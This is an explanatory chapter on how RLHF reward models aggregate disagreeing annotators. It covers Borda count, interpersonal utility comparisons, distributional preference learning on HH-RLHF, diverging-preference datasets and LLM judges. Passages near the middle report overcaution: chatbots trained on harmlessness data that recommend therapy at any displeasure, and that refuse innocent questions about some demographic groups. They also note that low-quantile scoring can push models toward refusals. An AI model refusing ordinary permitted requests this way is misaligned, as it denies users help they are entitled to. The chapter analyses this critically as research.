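Suppose 1% of users belong to a political movement and would each gain 200 from a chatbot that praises it, while everyone else would lose 1. Average utility would rise by 1.01, nearly as much as from mentioning the Pell Grant. Borda count limits the damage because each person's percentile ranks lie between 0 and 1, so 1% of users can change a response's Borda count by at most 0.01, however strong their preferences are.

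Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as generally favoring broad acceptability over deep support. It tends to choose compromises that no group strongly opposes, and critics object that it favors bland responses over distinctive ones. A rule that uses only rankings can't distinguish the political movement from the low-income students, because in both cases a minority gains a lot and everyone else loses a little.

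A developer might reasonably want to treat the two groups differently. The students need the information to pay for college, whereas the movement's members only feel strongly, and praising them might harm other people in ways the utilities leave out. But that judgment depends on what the preferences are about, which neither Borda count nor average utility takes into account.

Average utility also doesn't depend on how benefits are distributed. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 to everyone and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but someone who cares about equality would prefer the first response.

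### Whether strengths can be compared between people

The average of 1.2 in the college-aid example depends on measuring everyone's utility in the same unit. If we divide every low-income student's utilities by ten, their gain from the information becomes 1 and the average falls from 1.2 to −0.6. None of these students would make a different choice, even between gambles, so their behavior can't show which scale is right.

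From the 1930s, many economists came to accept Lionel Robbins's argument that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind", and concluded that comparing utilities between people is impossible (Sen, 1999, *The Possibility of Social Choice*). Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that such comparisons have "no meaning", and ruled them out in his impossibility theorem.

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. No such rule can simultaneously work for every possible set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, avoid having a dictator, and rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two. Borda count violates the last condition, which is why deleting C in the earlier example changed the order of A and B.

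Measuring each person's strength of preference would not by itself avoid the theorem. Sen proved that it still holds when each person has a cardinal utility but there is no common scale for comparing utilities between people. Even with perfect data on how much better each annotator finds one response than another, the developer would therefore have no way to add up the answers. Comparing utilities between people does avoid the theorem, but Sen argues that such comparisons can't be obtained directly from votes.

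*Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) defends comparing different people's utilities. We already do this when we can't use a concert ticket and wonder which friend would enjoy it most. Harsanyi argues that people's tastes differ because of their genes, education and experience, and that the same psychological laws determine how these factors affect everyone's utility. Our comparisons are often wrong because we know little about those laws, but they are still meaningful.

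Harsanyi thinks comparisons between people are easiest for ordinary pleasures and misfortunes and hardest for things like esoteric art, where an outsider may be unable to tell whether admirers really enjoy it. By this standard, the value of a grant to a student who can't otherwise afford college should be fairly easy to judge, but it may be impossible to tell whether one annotator enjoys an experimental poem more than another dislikes it.

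There is also a formal argument for adding utilities, based on a 1955 theorem by Harsanyi that Wojtowicz and colleagues cite. If society's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then its preferences must be represented by a weighted sum of individual utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and the answer in the college-aid example depends on them.

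One proposed common unit is the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. The idea comes from the economist Francis Edgeworth, and *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends it. It resembles Thurstone's use of perceptual noise as a unit of measurement. But a person who notices finer differences would have more units between the same two experiences, and so more influence, even if those experiences mattered no more to them than to others.

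Exact comparisons may not be necessary. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, objected that earlier work had considered only full comparability or none. In the later lecture, Sen gives the example that we can be confident Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost in total, even without an exact scale. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, similarly finds that very weak assumptions about comparability can rule out most of the options.

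In the college-aid example, suppose one unit of a low-income student's utility is worth w units of a well-off student's. Mentioning the grant then changes average utility by 2w − 0.8, which is positive whenever w is more than 0.4. A developer who knows only that w is between 0.5 and 2 can still be sure that mentioning the grant is better. If the low-income students' gain were 5 instead of 10, w would have to be more than 0.8, and the developer could no longer be sure.

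Other ethical theories need different comparisons. The maximin principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with John Rawls, favors whatever is best for the worst-off person, so it requires comparing how well off people are but not how much they gain. If low-income students without aid are the worst off, it supports mentioning the grant whether w is large or small.

Voting rules such as Borda count can also rank options without explicitly comparing people. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) accepts that social choice doesn't need such comparisons in a narrow sense, but argues that the claim that it needs them is still defensible in a broader sense. Borda count in effect imposes a common scale, since one place in a well-off user's ranking counts as much as one place in a low-income student's. This treats people equally as voters, but there is no reason to expect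 one place to be worth the same to each of them.

Sen adds that utility may be the wrong thing to compare. People who have long been poor or oppressed may adjust their desires to what seems possible, so their preferences can understate what they lack. Sen would look instead at people's resources and what they can do with them. A student who has given up on college might see little value in reading about the Pell Grant, so even a perfect measure of that student's strength of preference might understate how much the information could help.

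## Distributional preference learning on helpful and harmless data

In the college-aid example, the reward model lacks a fact about the user. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their remedy on data where the model lacks a simpler piece of information, namely which question the annotator was answering.

The data come from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic that Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators chatted with a language model, saw two responses at each turn and picked one. Some asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful and honest response. Others tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response, which the dataset labels as rejected. The first batch had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Later batches were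 mostly about helpfulness, which makes up about 73% of the full dataset according to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024).

The interface also let annotators record how strong each preference was. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons marked as weakest and weighted the rest equally.

The two standards conflict when someone asks for help with a crime, because a full answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one standard does much worse than chance on the other. If annotators use each standard half the time, their choices between the answer and the refusal split about evenly, and a Bradley-Terry model trained on that comparison gives the two responses roughly equal scores. It would also give roughly equal scores to two recipes that everyone finds equally good.

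In the original data, however, the prompt usually reveals which standard the annotator used, because annotators who were testing for harm wrote harmful prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues noticed that their reward models relied on this, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the human annotator, the two agreed 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the annotators. The relabeling makes the test clean because the team knows what the method should find. But it also means that the team partly created the hidden context, so the results don't show how much of it the published dataset contains.

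### A range of scores for each response

Distributional preference learning gives each response a probability distribution over scores. To predict a choice between two responses, the model in effect draws a score independently from each distribution and picks the response with the higher score.

In the mean-and-variance version, the network produces two numbers for each response, a mean μ and a spread σ, and the scores follow a normal distribution. If the annotator chose A over B, the loss is

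−log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Suppose A's mean is 1 higher than B's. If both spreads are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of annotators will choose A, and if both are 2, it predicts 64%. Widening the spreads raises the loss from 0.08 to 0.45 when the annotator chooses A, but lowers it from 2.54 to 1.02 when the annotator chooses B. Training therefore tends to widen the spread where the model's predictions keep failing.

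The categorical version uses ten possible scores, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the network gives each response a probability for each score. The loss is

−log (sum over all pairs of scores i, j of p(i | A) × p(j | B) × w),

where w is 1 if i is higher than j, ½ if they tie and 0 otherwise. This distribution can have two peaks, such as a high one for annotators who want a full answer and a low one for those who want a refusal. Siththaranjan and colleagues also added a small bonus for spreading out the probabilities, to stabilize training, so the width of the distribution depends partly on the size of that bonus.

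To summarize a whole dataset, they borrow r², the share of variance explained, from regression:

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within a response).

If the mean scores of different responses have a variance of 4, and the variance of a single response's score averages 1, then r² is 0.8. The paper attributes the remaining 20% of the variance to hidden context.

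The spread is supposed to represent hidden context, so it should not shrink as the dataset grows. In the college-aid example, users' utilities for mentioning the grant have a standard deviation of 4.4. Surveying another million customers would make the company more certain of that figure but would not reduce it.

### A test with known utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data. Each alternative is a number a between 0 and 1. Its utility is a if a is below 0.8, and otherwise either 2a or 0, depending on a coin flip hidden from the model. The average utility is a in both ranges, so the alternative with the highest average utility is 1.

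Ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda count, as the paper's theorem predicts. The Borda count rises to 0.9 as a approaches 0.8, then drops to 0.45 and reaches only 0.55 at the top of the range, so the best alternative ranks about level with a = 0.45. The distributional models correctly gave wide spreads to the alternatives above 0.8.

But if the utility above 0.8 were 200a or 0 instead of 2a or 0, no choice would change, because 2a already beats everything below 0.8. The average utility of the best alternative would rise from 1 to 100, but the model would receive the same data and learn the same spreads. The spreads therefore show where the coin flip affects utility, but not by how much.

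### Results on HH-RLHF

For the main experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a small open language model, on each standard separately and on both together.

| Training data | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions have a clearly lower r² on the combined data, where the standard is hidden. The drop is more informative than the values, because the values differ a lot between the two versions even on identical data. The formula for r² is also flawed because it counts variation in mean scores between prompts, which the choices don't determine, since annotators only compared responses to the same prompt. If mean scores vary within a prompt with a variance of 1, and each response also has a variance of 1, r² is 0.5. Adding a different constant to the scores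 for each prompt, with a variance of 7 between prompts, raises r² to 0.89 without changing any predicted preference between responses to the same prompt.

They then tested whether the models would favor harmful answers, using 187 prompts written to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. For each prompt, either ChatGPT or Claude had refused and the other had complied. A reward model fails on a pair of responses if it scores the harmful one higher.

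They scored the distributional models in two ways, using either the mean or the 0.01-quantile, the score that only 1% of the distribution falls below (μ − 2.33σ for a normal distribution). Suppose a refusal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while a harmful answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The harmful answer scores higher on the mean, but the refusal scores higher on the 0.01-quantile (−1.2 versus −2.5). Bai and colleagues had already written that there is "no good reason" to use a preference score directly as the reward, and suggested penalizing bad behavior more heavily.

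| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, by mean | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, by low quantile | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
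| Categorical, by low quantile | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both distributional models did worse than the standard one when judged by their means, so all of the improvement comes from using the low quantile. With it, the categorical model improved substantially, failing on 25 pairs compared with the standard model's 47. The mean-and-variance model failed on 38, and a difference of nine pairs could easily be chance. No one trained a chatbot on these scores, so the experiment measures which responses training would reward, not how a trained chatbot would behave.

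The method does not guarantee that the harmful answer will get the wider spread. A refusal also rates differently under the two standards, since it is harmless but unhelpful. If the refusal had the wider spread, low-quantile scoring would favor the harmful answer.

### What the spread can recover

The distributional model is trained on the same choices as a Bradley-Terry model, so its extra output must come from extra assumptions. Choices still don't determine the overall scale, as Fang and colleagues prove for the mean-and-variance version. The scale can also differ between prompts. If a developer multiplied the means and spreads for a spelling prompt by 100 and left those for a medical prompt unchanged, the model would fit the data equally well. The size of a spread therefore can't show that people care more about one prompt than another.

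The normal distribution is also restrictive because its mean equals its median, so the response the majority prefers must have the higher mean. To fit the 80–20 split in the college-aid example, a mean-and-variance model must give the response that mentions the grant a lower mean than the alternative, by 0.84 times the combined spread √(σ_A² + σ_B²), even though mentioning the grant has the higher average utility.

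The categorical version can avoid this error, but it gets no information about when it should. Suppose it puts the response without the grant at 4/9. It could give the grant response an 80% chance of scoring 3/9 and a 20% chance of scoring 1, for a mean of 0.47, or it could move that 20% down to 5/9, for a mean of 0.38. Both distributions predict the same 80–20 split, but the grant response is better on average only under the first. The bonus for spreading out probabilities, or some regularity in the network, will favor one of the distributions regardless of how much the students need the money.

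The assumption that scores vary independently can also be wrong. In the artificial test, one coin flip determines the utility of every alternative above 0.8, so the larger of two such alternatives wins 75% of the time. With independent coin flips, it would win 62.5% of the time. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) points out that in Thurstone's family of models, comparisons identify only the variance of the difference between two scores. A variance of 2 could come from two independent scores that each have a variance of 1, or from scores that each have a variance of 10 but mostly rise and fall together, perhaps because some annotators like everything and others like nothing. So even the claim that a particular response is divisive depends partly on the independence assumption.

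### Disagreement or the model's own mistakes

Later versions of the method often interpret the spread differently. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) also gives each response a normal distribution, and notes that training lowers the variance when the model predicts a choice correctly and raises it when the model is wrong. A network that doesn't understand a chemistry question will often be wrong, even if every chemist would choose the same answer. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, which uses a categorical distribution, treats the spread as a sign of both annotator disagreement and low model confidence. More data or a better network could raise the model's confidence, so a spread that reflects both might shrink.

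In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) object that a normal distribution has only one peak, whereas opinions about a response often form separate clusters. Their model starts from random noise and refines it into a score. Repeating this many times produces scores whose distribution can take any shape. They checked the model against responses that several people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. About 24% of these responses had both low and high ratings.

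The model's scores formed separate clusters for 63% of the responses that had both low and high ratings, compared with 38% of the responses whose ratings differed by at most one point. So the distribution's shape tracks human disagreement, though with many false alarms. But this model learned from ratings on up to 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence, and those ratings contain much more information than choices. Wang and colleagues also trained a version on choices alone. Because it had no scores to learn from, they set the target for the chosen response one unit above the target for the rejected response in every pair, which treats every preference as equally strong. They did not compare that version with the repeated ratings.

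The results also suggest that the spread reflects more than disagreement among annotators. When the model skipped the 30% of cases where the score distributions of its top two candidates overlapped most, its accuracy at picking correct solutions to math problems rose from 51% to 57%. Annotators' values don't affect whether a solution is correct, so the overlap probably reflects the model's own uncertainty. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) ran a better test of hidden context by examining whether the spread distinguishes real disagreement from agreement on comparisons labeled by several annotators.

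Fang and colleagues try to fix the scale by adding labels for single responses. Each label records whether a response is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one, roughly "bad", "normal" or "good". If a response's score is normally distributed, the probabilities of exceeding the two thresholds determine its mean and standard deviation. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1 and the score exceeds them with probabilities of 84% and 50%, the mean and standard deviation must both be 1.

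In their experiments, a mean-and-variance model without these labels performed about as well as Bradley-Terry, and its means and spreads were strongly correlated, so the spread added little. With the labels, RewardBench accuracy after training on one dataset rose from 73% to between 78% and 82%. Some of this gain may come from the other reward model or strong language model that supplied the labels, since the Bradley-Terry baseline did not get the same help.

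The labels also don't record disagreement. Fang and colleagues compute one quality score for each response and compare it with the two thresholds, so a given response always gets the same label. A network could predict these labels perfectly without reporting any spread. The theorem requires the probability that a response's utility exceeds each threshold as the hidden context varies, and measuring that would take labels from many people.

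### When a low quantile protects a minority

Low-quantile scoring seems well suited to protecting people whose harm would be outweighed in an average. If a response slightly pleases 95% of users and badly harms the other 5%, its 0.01-quantile reflects the harm, and a response that is acceptable to everyone will score higher. The 0.01-quantile would not reflect harm to a group smaller than 1%, even if the model predicted everyone's utilities exactly.

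In the college-aid example, the result depends on where each person's scale starts. The table describes the low-income students in two ways. In both, they gain 10 from the information, so they make the same choices.

| Low-income students' utilities | Low quantile if the grant is left out | Low quantile if the grant is mentioned | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 without the information, 10 with it | 0 | −1 | Leave it out |
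| −10 without the information, 0 with it | −10 | −1 | Mention it |

Average utility is 1.2 higher for mentioning the grant in both rows. The low-quantile ranking reverses because it depends on who is worst off, much as the maximin principle does. Comparison data can't show who that is, so a developer who wants to protect low-income students must first decide that missing the information leaves them badly off.

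A normal distribution makes the problem worse because it is symmetric. With the utilities in the first row, mentioning the grant has a mean utility of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4, so a normal distribution puts the 0.01-quantile at −9.0, even though nobody loses more than 1. The students' high utility widens the distribution in both directions, so low-quantile scoring penalizes the response for being so valuable to them.

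In other cases, using the low quantile mainly makes the model cautious, because a vague answer or a refusal may leave everyone mildly dissatisfied and so have a narrow spread of scores. Bai and colleagues describe earlier chatbots that had learned too much from the harmlessness data and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, a problem partly explained by the data itself. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of the conversations that annotators had chosen as less harmful. In 44.5%, the model had failed to perform, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the question. Another 43.7% were still harmful, but less so than the alternative. Only 11.8% were acceptable refusals or explanations.

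The 66% helpfulness accuracy in Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment doesn't rule out excessive caution, because most prompts in that test are harmless requests. Innocent questions about sensitive subjects would be a harder test. Chehbouni and colleagues found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness prompts, and that models trained on HH-RLHF can refuse innocent questions about some demographic groups more often than about others. If the helpfulness and harmlessness standards diverge most on such subjects, low-quantile scoring could make the chatbot less useful to the minorities it was meant to protect.

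Later experiments give modest support for using a low quantile. Fang and colleagues used their models to pick the best of several responses, and another reward model rated the picks higher when they used lower quantiles. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from their diffusion model's mean score, which improved its results by only 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. Neither group checked whether the people with the most at stake were better off.

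When people want different things, a developer may do better to learn what each person wants. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) tested this in a simulated navigation task with ten destinations that users might prefer. The distributional model converged on a single destination, while a method that inferred each user's preference reached the user's preferred destination more often.

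## Reward models and annotators who disagree

Suppose four annotators compare responses A and B. Two find A slightly better and two find B slightly better. On a second pair, they split evenly again, but each finds their preferred response much better. The preference probability is 50% for both pairs, so a Bradley-Terry model that fits the choices gives both a reward gap of zero. If users feel as the annotators do, they won't much mind which response a chatbot gives from the first pair, but either response from the second will badly disappoint half of them.

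*Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang and colleagues, finds that in practice reward models often produce about as large a gap between two responses' rewards when annotators are divided as when they agree.

### Two datasets with several annotators per pair

In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. They could call a tie, and otherwise they marked their preferred response as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and its annotators didn't compare the responses directly. Three to five people rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and Zhang and colleagues subtracted one rating from the other. They counted a difference of 1 as a slight preference and a difference of 2 or more as a significant one. (These ratings are separate from the strength labels in HelpSteer2-Preference.)

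Subtracting one rating from another cancels out an annotator's tendency to rate everything highly. But an annotator who only gives 3s and 4s can never show a significant preference, however strongly they feel.

A pair has diverging preferences if annotators favor different responses and at least one of them has more than a slight preference. Only the second pair in the opening example meets this definition. Preferences diverge on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response has at least one annotator who significantly prefers it.

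Developers usually don't publish these disagreements. The original HelpSteer2 release left out the pairs annotators disagreed on most, and both datasets had only combined labels until Zhang and colleagues released each annotator's labels.

### What the annotators disagreed about

To find out why preferences diverge, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into categories. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

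| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% | Told to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself as a server and the other shows a command prompt |
| Length | 38% | 44% | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is a better gift |
| Format | 20% | 32% | A numbered list or headings in a comparison of two styles of hot pot |
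| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, one more technical |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | Whether to list acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically |
| Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Whether to attempt a garbled arithmetic question |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government |
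| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | Two ways to reject the premise that Latinos are privileged |
| Errors | 14% | 24% | An answer that recommends the wrong algorithm for a problem in number theory |

They report that factors such as length, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements, and conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than mistakes. When three of them independently labeled another 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of about 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

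The causes of disagreement were inferred from the responses, and nobody asked the annotators. If one response is seven times as long as the other, a reader will attribute the disagreement to length, even if it arose because a tired annotator clicked the wrong button.

Most of these causes are also very different from the college-aid example. An annotator may sincerely find a 53-word answer about necklaces significantly better, even though the choice matters little. If at least one annotator on each side says "significantly", that is better evidence of a real conflict than an even split, but it doesn't show that the conflict is serious.

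### Firm predictions on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. They trained some on the majority's choice for each pair and others on every annotator's label separately. For the Bradley-Terry models, they recorded the probability assigned to the response the model scored higher, which is always at least 50%.

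On MultiPref, the model trained on majority choices assigned an average probability of 79% to the response it scored higher when no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and 66% when most annotators called a tie. Training on every label lowered these averages to 67% and 58%. For Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a much larger Bradley-Terry model, they were 84% and 76%, so its average was well above 50% even when most annotators called a tie.

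The models treated diverging pairs much like agreed ones, even after training on every label. If a small reward gap is taken as a sign of disagreement, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen diverging pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed one, and guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority choices scored 0.458, and the one trained on every label scored 0.438. Training on every label therefore made the model less confident overall, but not especially so on diverging pairs.

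The similarity is weaker for another kind of reward model, which predicts HelpSteer2 ratings directly. When it was trained on combined ratings, its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 0.86 on ties and 1.22 on diverging pairs, about halfway between the other two. On pairs where different annotators significantly preferred different responses, the difference was 1.34.

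A firm prediction can be correct even when annotators disagree about a pair. If three annotators choose A and one chooses B, a preference probability of 75% is right. The reward model also has no votes for a new pair and must predict from the text whether people will disagree. But a developer can't treat a large reward gap as a sign that most people agree, let alone that those in the minority don't care much.

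### Training on the strength of each vote

Zhang and colleagues' own distributional reward model adapts the mean-and-variance method of Siththaranjan and colleagues and allows the two responses' scores to be correlated. The standard deviation of the difference between the scores is then

√(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B),

where ρ is the correlation between the scores.

The earlier method learns only from which response won, while this one assigns each label an interval of reward differences (A's reward minus B's), as ordinal regression does. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and one of 1.5 or more is a significant preference for A. The intervals for B mirror these. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the predicted share of each label and the share of annotators who gave it.

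Both pairs in the opening example have a mean difference of zero, but their labels now distinguish them. With a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts 38% ties, 24% slight preferences each way and 7% significant preferences each way. With a standard deviation of 4, it predicts 10% ties, 10% slight preferences each way and 35% significant preferences each way. A standard deviation of about 1 best fits the pair with four slight preferences, while the largest value allowed in training best fits the pair with four strong preferences.

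The thresholds also set the overall scale, which choices alone don't determine. But the researchers chose the thresholds by hand and used the same ones for every prompt, so comparing strength of preference across prompts still depends on each label meaning the same thing for all of them.

The correlation, ρ, accounts for responses that the same people tend to like or dislike. Two similar poems might each divide readers sharply, even though hardly anyone likes one and dislikes the other. If each poem's score has a standard deviation of 2 and the scores are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of 2.83, and the model wrongly predicts many strong preferences between the poems. A correlation of 0.9 lowers the standard deviation of the difference to 0.89. During training, Zhang and colleagues set ρ to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant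 that they tuned. They leave ρ out when they test the model.

To detect disagreement, they subtract a multiple of the two spreads from the difference between the means. A low result suggests that preferences diverge.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority choices | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
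| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| New mean-and-variance method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |

The new method predicts choices as well as Bradley-Terry and detects disagreement better. On HelpSteer2, however, it detects disagreement only slightly better than the earlier method. A model that predicts the share of annotators who will give each rating from 1 to 5 did best there, with an AUROC of 0.648.

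The new model learns from ties and from the strength of each vote, which the earlier loss does not use, and it also allows for correlation. Much of the improvement over the earlier method may come from the extra information in the labels.

An AUROC of 0.615 is still low for practical use. If the detector's scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, a threshold that caught half of the diverging pairs would also flag about a third of those on which annotators agreed. The test sets are also small. If about 55 of the 500 MultiPref pairs are strongly divided, the standard error is around 0.04, so Bradley-Terry's AUROC of 0.458 is consistent with guessing.

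### Language models as judges

Developers often evaluate chatbots by asking another language model which of two responses is better. Zhang and colleagues gave a language model a standard judging prompt from Chatbot Arena and counted how often it picked a winner rather than a tie.

| Human annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
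| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverged, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner just as often when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it called more ties overall on pairs where annotators disagreed, but not on those where they disagreed strongly.

This can penalize a chatbot for following a deliberate policy. A developer might want it to refuse whenever a substantial group of users would consider an answer dangerous. In MultiPref comparisons where annotators disagreed on whether an answer or a refusal was better, the judge favored the answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Between two refusals, it usually preferred one that encouraged the user to seek professional help and marked down a plain statement that the chatbot could not comply. For underspecified prompts, a judge gave responses that covered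 several interpretations an average of 8.5 out of 10, and those that asked the user what they meant 6.9.

Zhang and colleagues also used their ratings-based model to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Of the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the benchmark's judge preferred compliance every time. In six others, one chatbot asked for clarification, and the judge preferred the other chatbot's response in five of them. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from general tests of ability or scoring them separately.

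Disagreement can also make judges look better than they are. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) explains that researchers often compare a judge with the pooled verdict of several people, but compare people only with one another. Suppose every person independently gives the most common verdict 80% of the time. Two people then agree 68% of the time, while one person agrees with the majority of three others 74% of the time. A judge no better than an ordinary person would appear to beat human agreement by six points. When the study compared people in the same way as the judges, people did better overall on all three of its benchmarks, which include summaries of code and descriptions of code changes.

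### More than one acceptable response

A forced choice always produces a winner, even if the annotator would be happy with either response. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how often this might matter by asking people in Malaysia whether each response was acceptable. One of their examples is the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined Malaya, so either year can be a reasonable answer.

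Chua and colleagues took topics from Malaysian online discussions and used three language models to write three responses to each prompt. The analysis covers 20 participants and 107 prompts. Three people judged the responses to each prompt and could accept any number of them, including none. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses each had the support of two or more people. Training toward a single winner would discard the other supported responses, which Chua and colleagues call a hidden consensus.

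Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each judgment were independent and had a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have two or more responses with majority support, which is close to the 79% observed. Under the same assumption, two or more responses would receive unanimous approval on about 18% of prompts, compared with 21.5% in the study. So these counts mainly show that people found most of the responses acceptable.

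The written explanations are better evidence that people had good reasons for accepting different responses. On a prompt about expressing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted practical advice, and two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations. Chua and colleagues also checked whether people who accepted more responses were being indiscriminate. They found no sign that these people agreed less with the majority, although with a sample of 20 they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

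The study did not train a reward model. Reward models score every response, so they don't discard the runner-up in the way the study describes, and two equally popular responses can both score highly. The runner-up can be lost later, if a light penalty lets training turn a small reward gap into a near-certain choice of the higher-scoring response. Acceptability is also a yes-or-no judgment, so it doesn't measure how much people would mind getting their second choice.

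### Error or difference of taste

How often annotators disagree doesn't show how much of their disagreement is error. Four annotators with identical tastes would disagree on 34% of pairs if each had an independent 10% chance of choosing the wrong response by accident.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that a single anonymous choice from each annotator can't settle the matter. A 50% split could come from two firm camps, from people who all waver, or from people who have no preference and pick at random because the form requires an answer. A "no preference" option reveals the last group. To measure the firm camps, developers need to ask the same people twice:

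chance that two annotators disagree − chance that one annotator contradicts their own earlier choice = τ/2.

Here τ measures lasting disagreement between annotators. It depends on the difference between how often two annotators disagree and how often one annotator gives a different answer when asked again. On an evenly split pair, two annotators disagree half the time. If nobody ever changes their mind, the difference is 0.5 and τ is 1. If everyone chooses at random each time, annotators also contradict themselves half the time, so the difference and τ are both zero.

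In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared responses to their own ChatGPT queries, then judged 75 of the comparisons again three days later. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. If MultiPref's annotators reversed their choices 32% of the time, τ on an evenly split pair would be only 0.36. This estimate is rough because some of the ten people may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other response, and because judging answers to one's own questions is a different task.

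People repeated 74% of their "much better" choices and 59% of their "slightly better" ones. This is consistent with people wavering less when their preferences are stronger, but the sample is so small that the difference could be chance.

Other repeated judgments look less consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares scores that the same annotator gave to two very similar items on a 100-point scale. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with participants from 75 countries, and in 36% of cases in PluriHarms, which covers harmful prompts. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harm and a reworded version 0.

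Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many annotators have no settled preference to measure. They also found that the more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so removing inconsistent annotators would change the results as well as reduce noise. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent whether or not they read carefully, which might explain part of the difference.

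Annotators may also keep disagreeing for reasons other than taste. An annotator who doesn't know the correct dose of a drug will probably miss the same error twice. Another may consistently read "helpful" as "informative" while a colleague reads it as "emotionally supportive". Clearer instructions would resolve that disagreement, and a personalized chatbot would be the wrong remedy.

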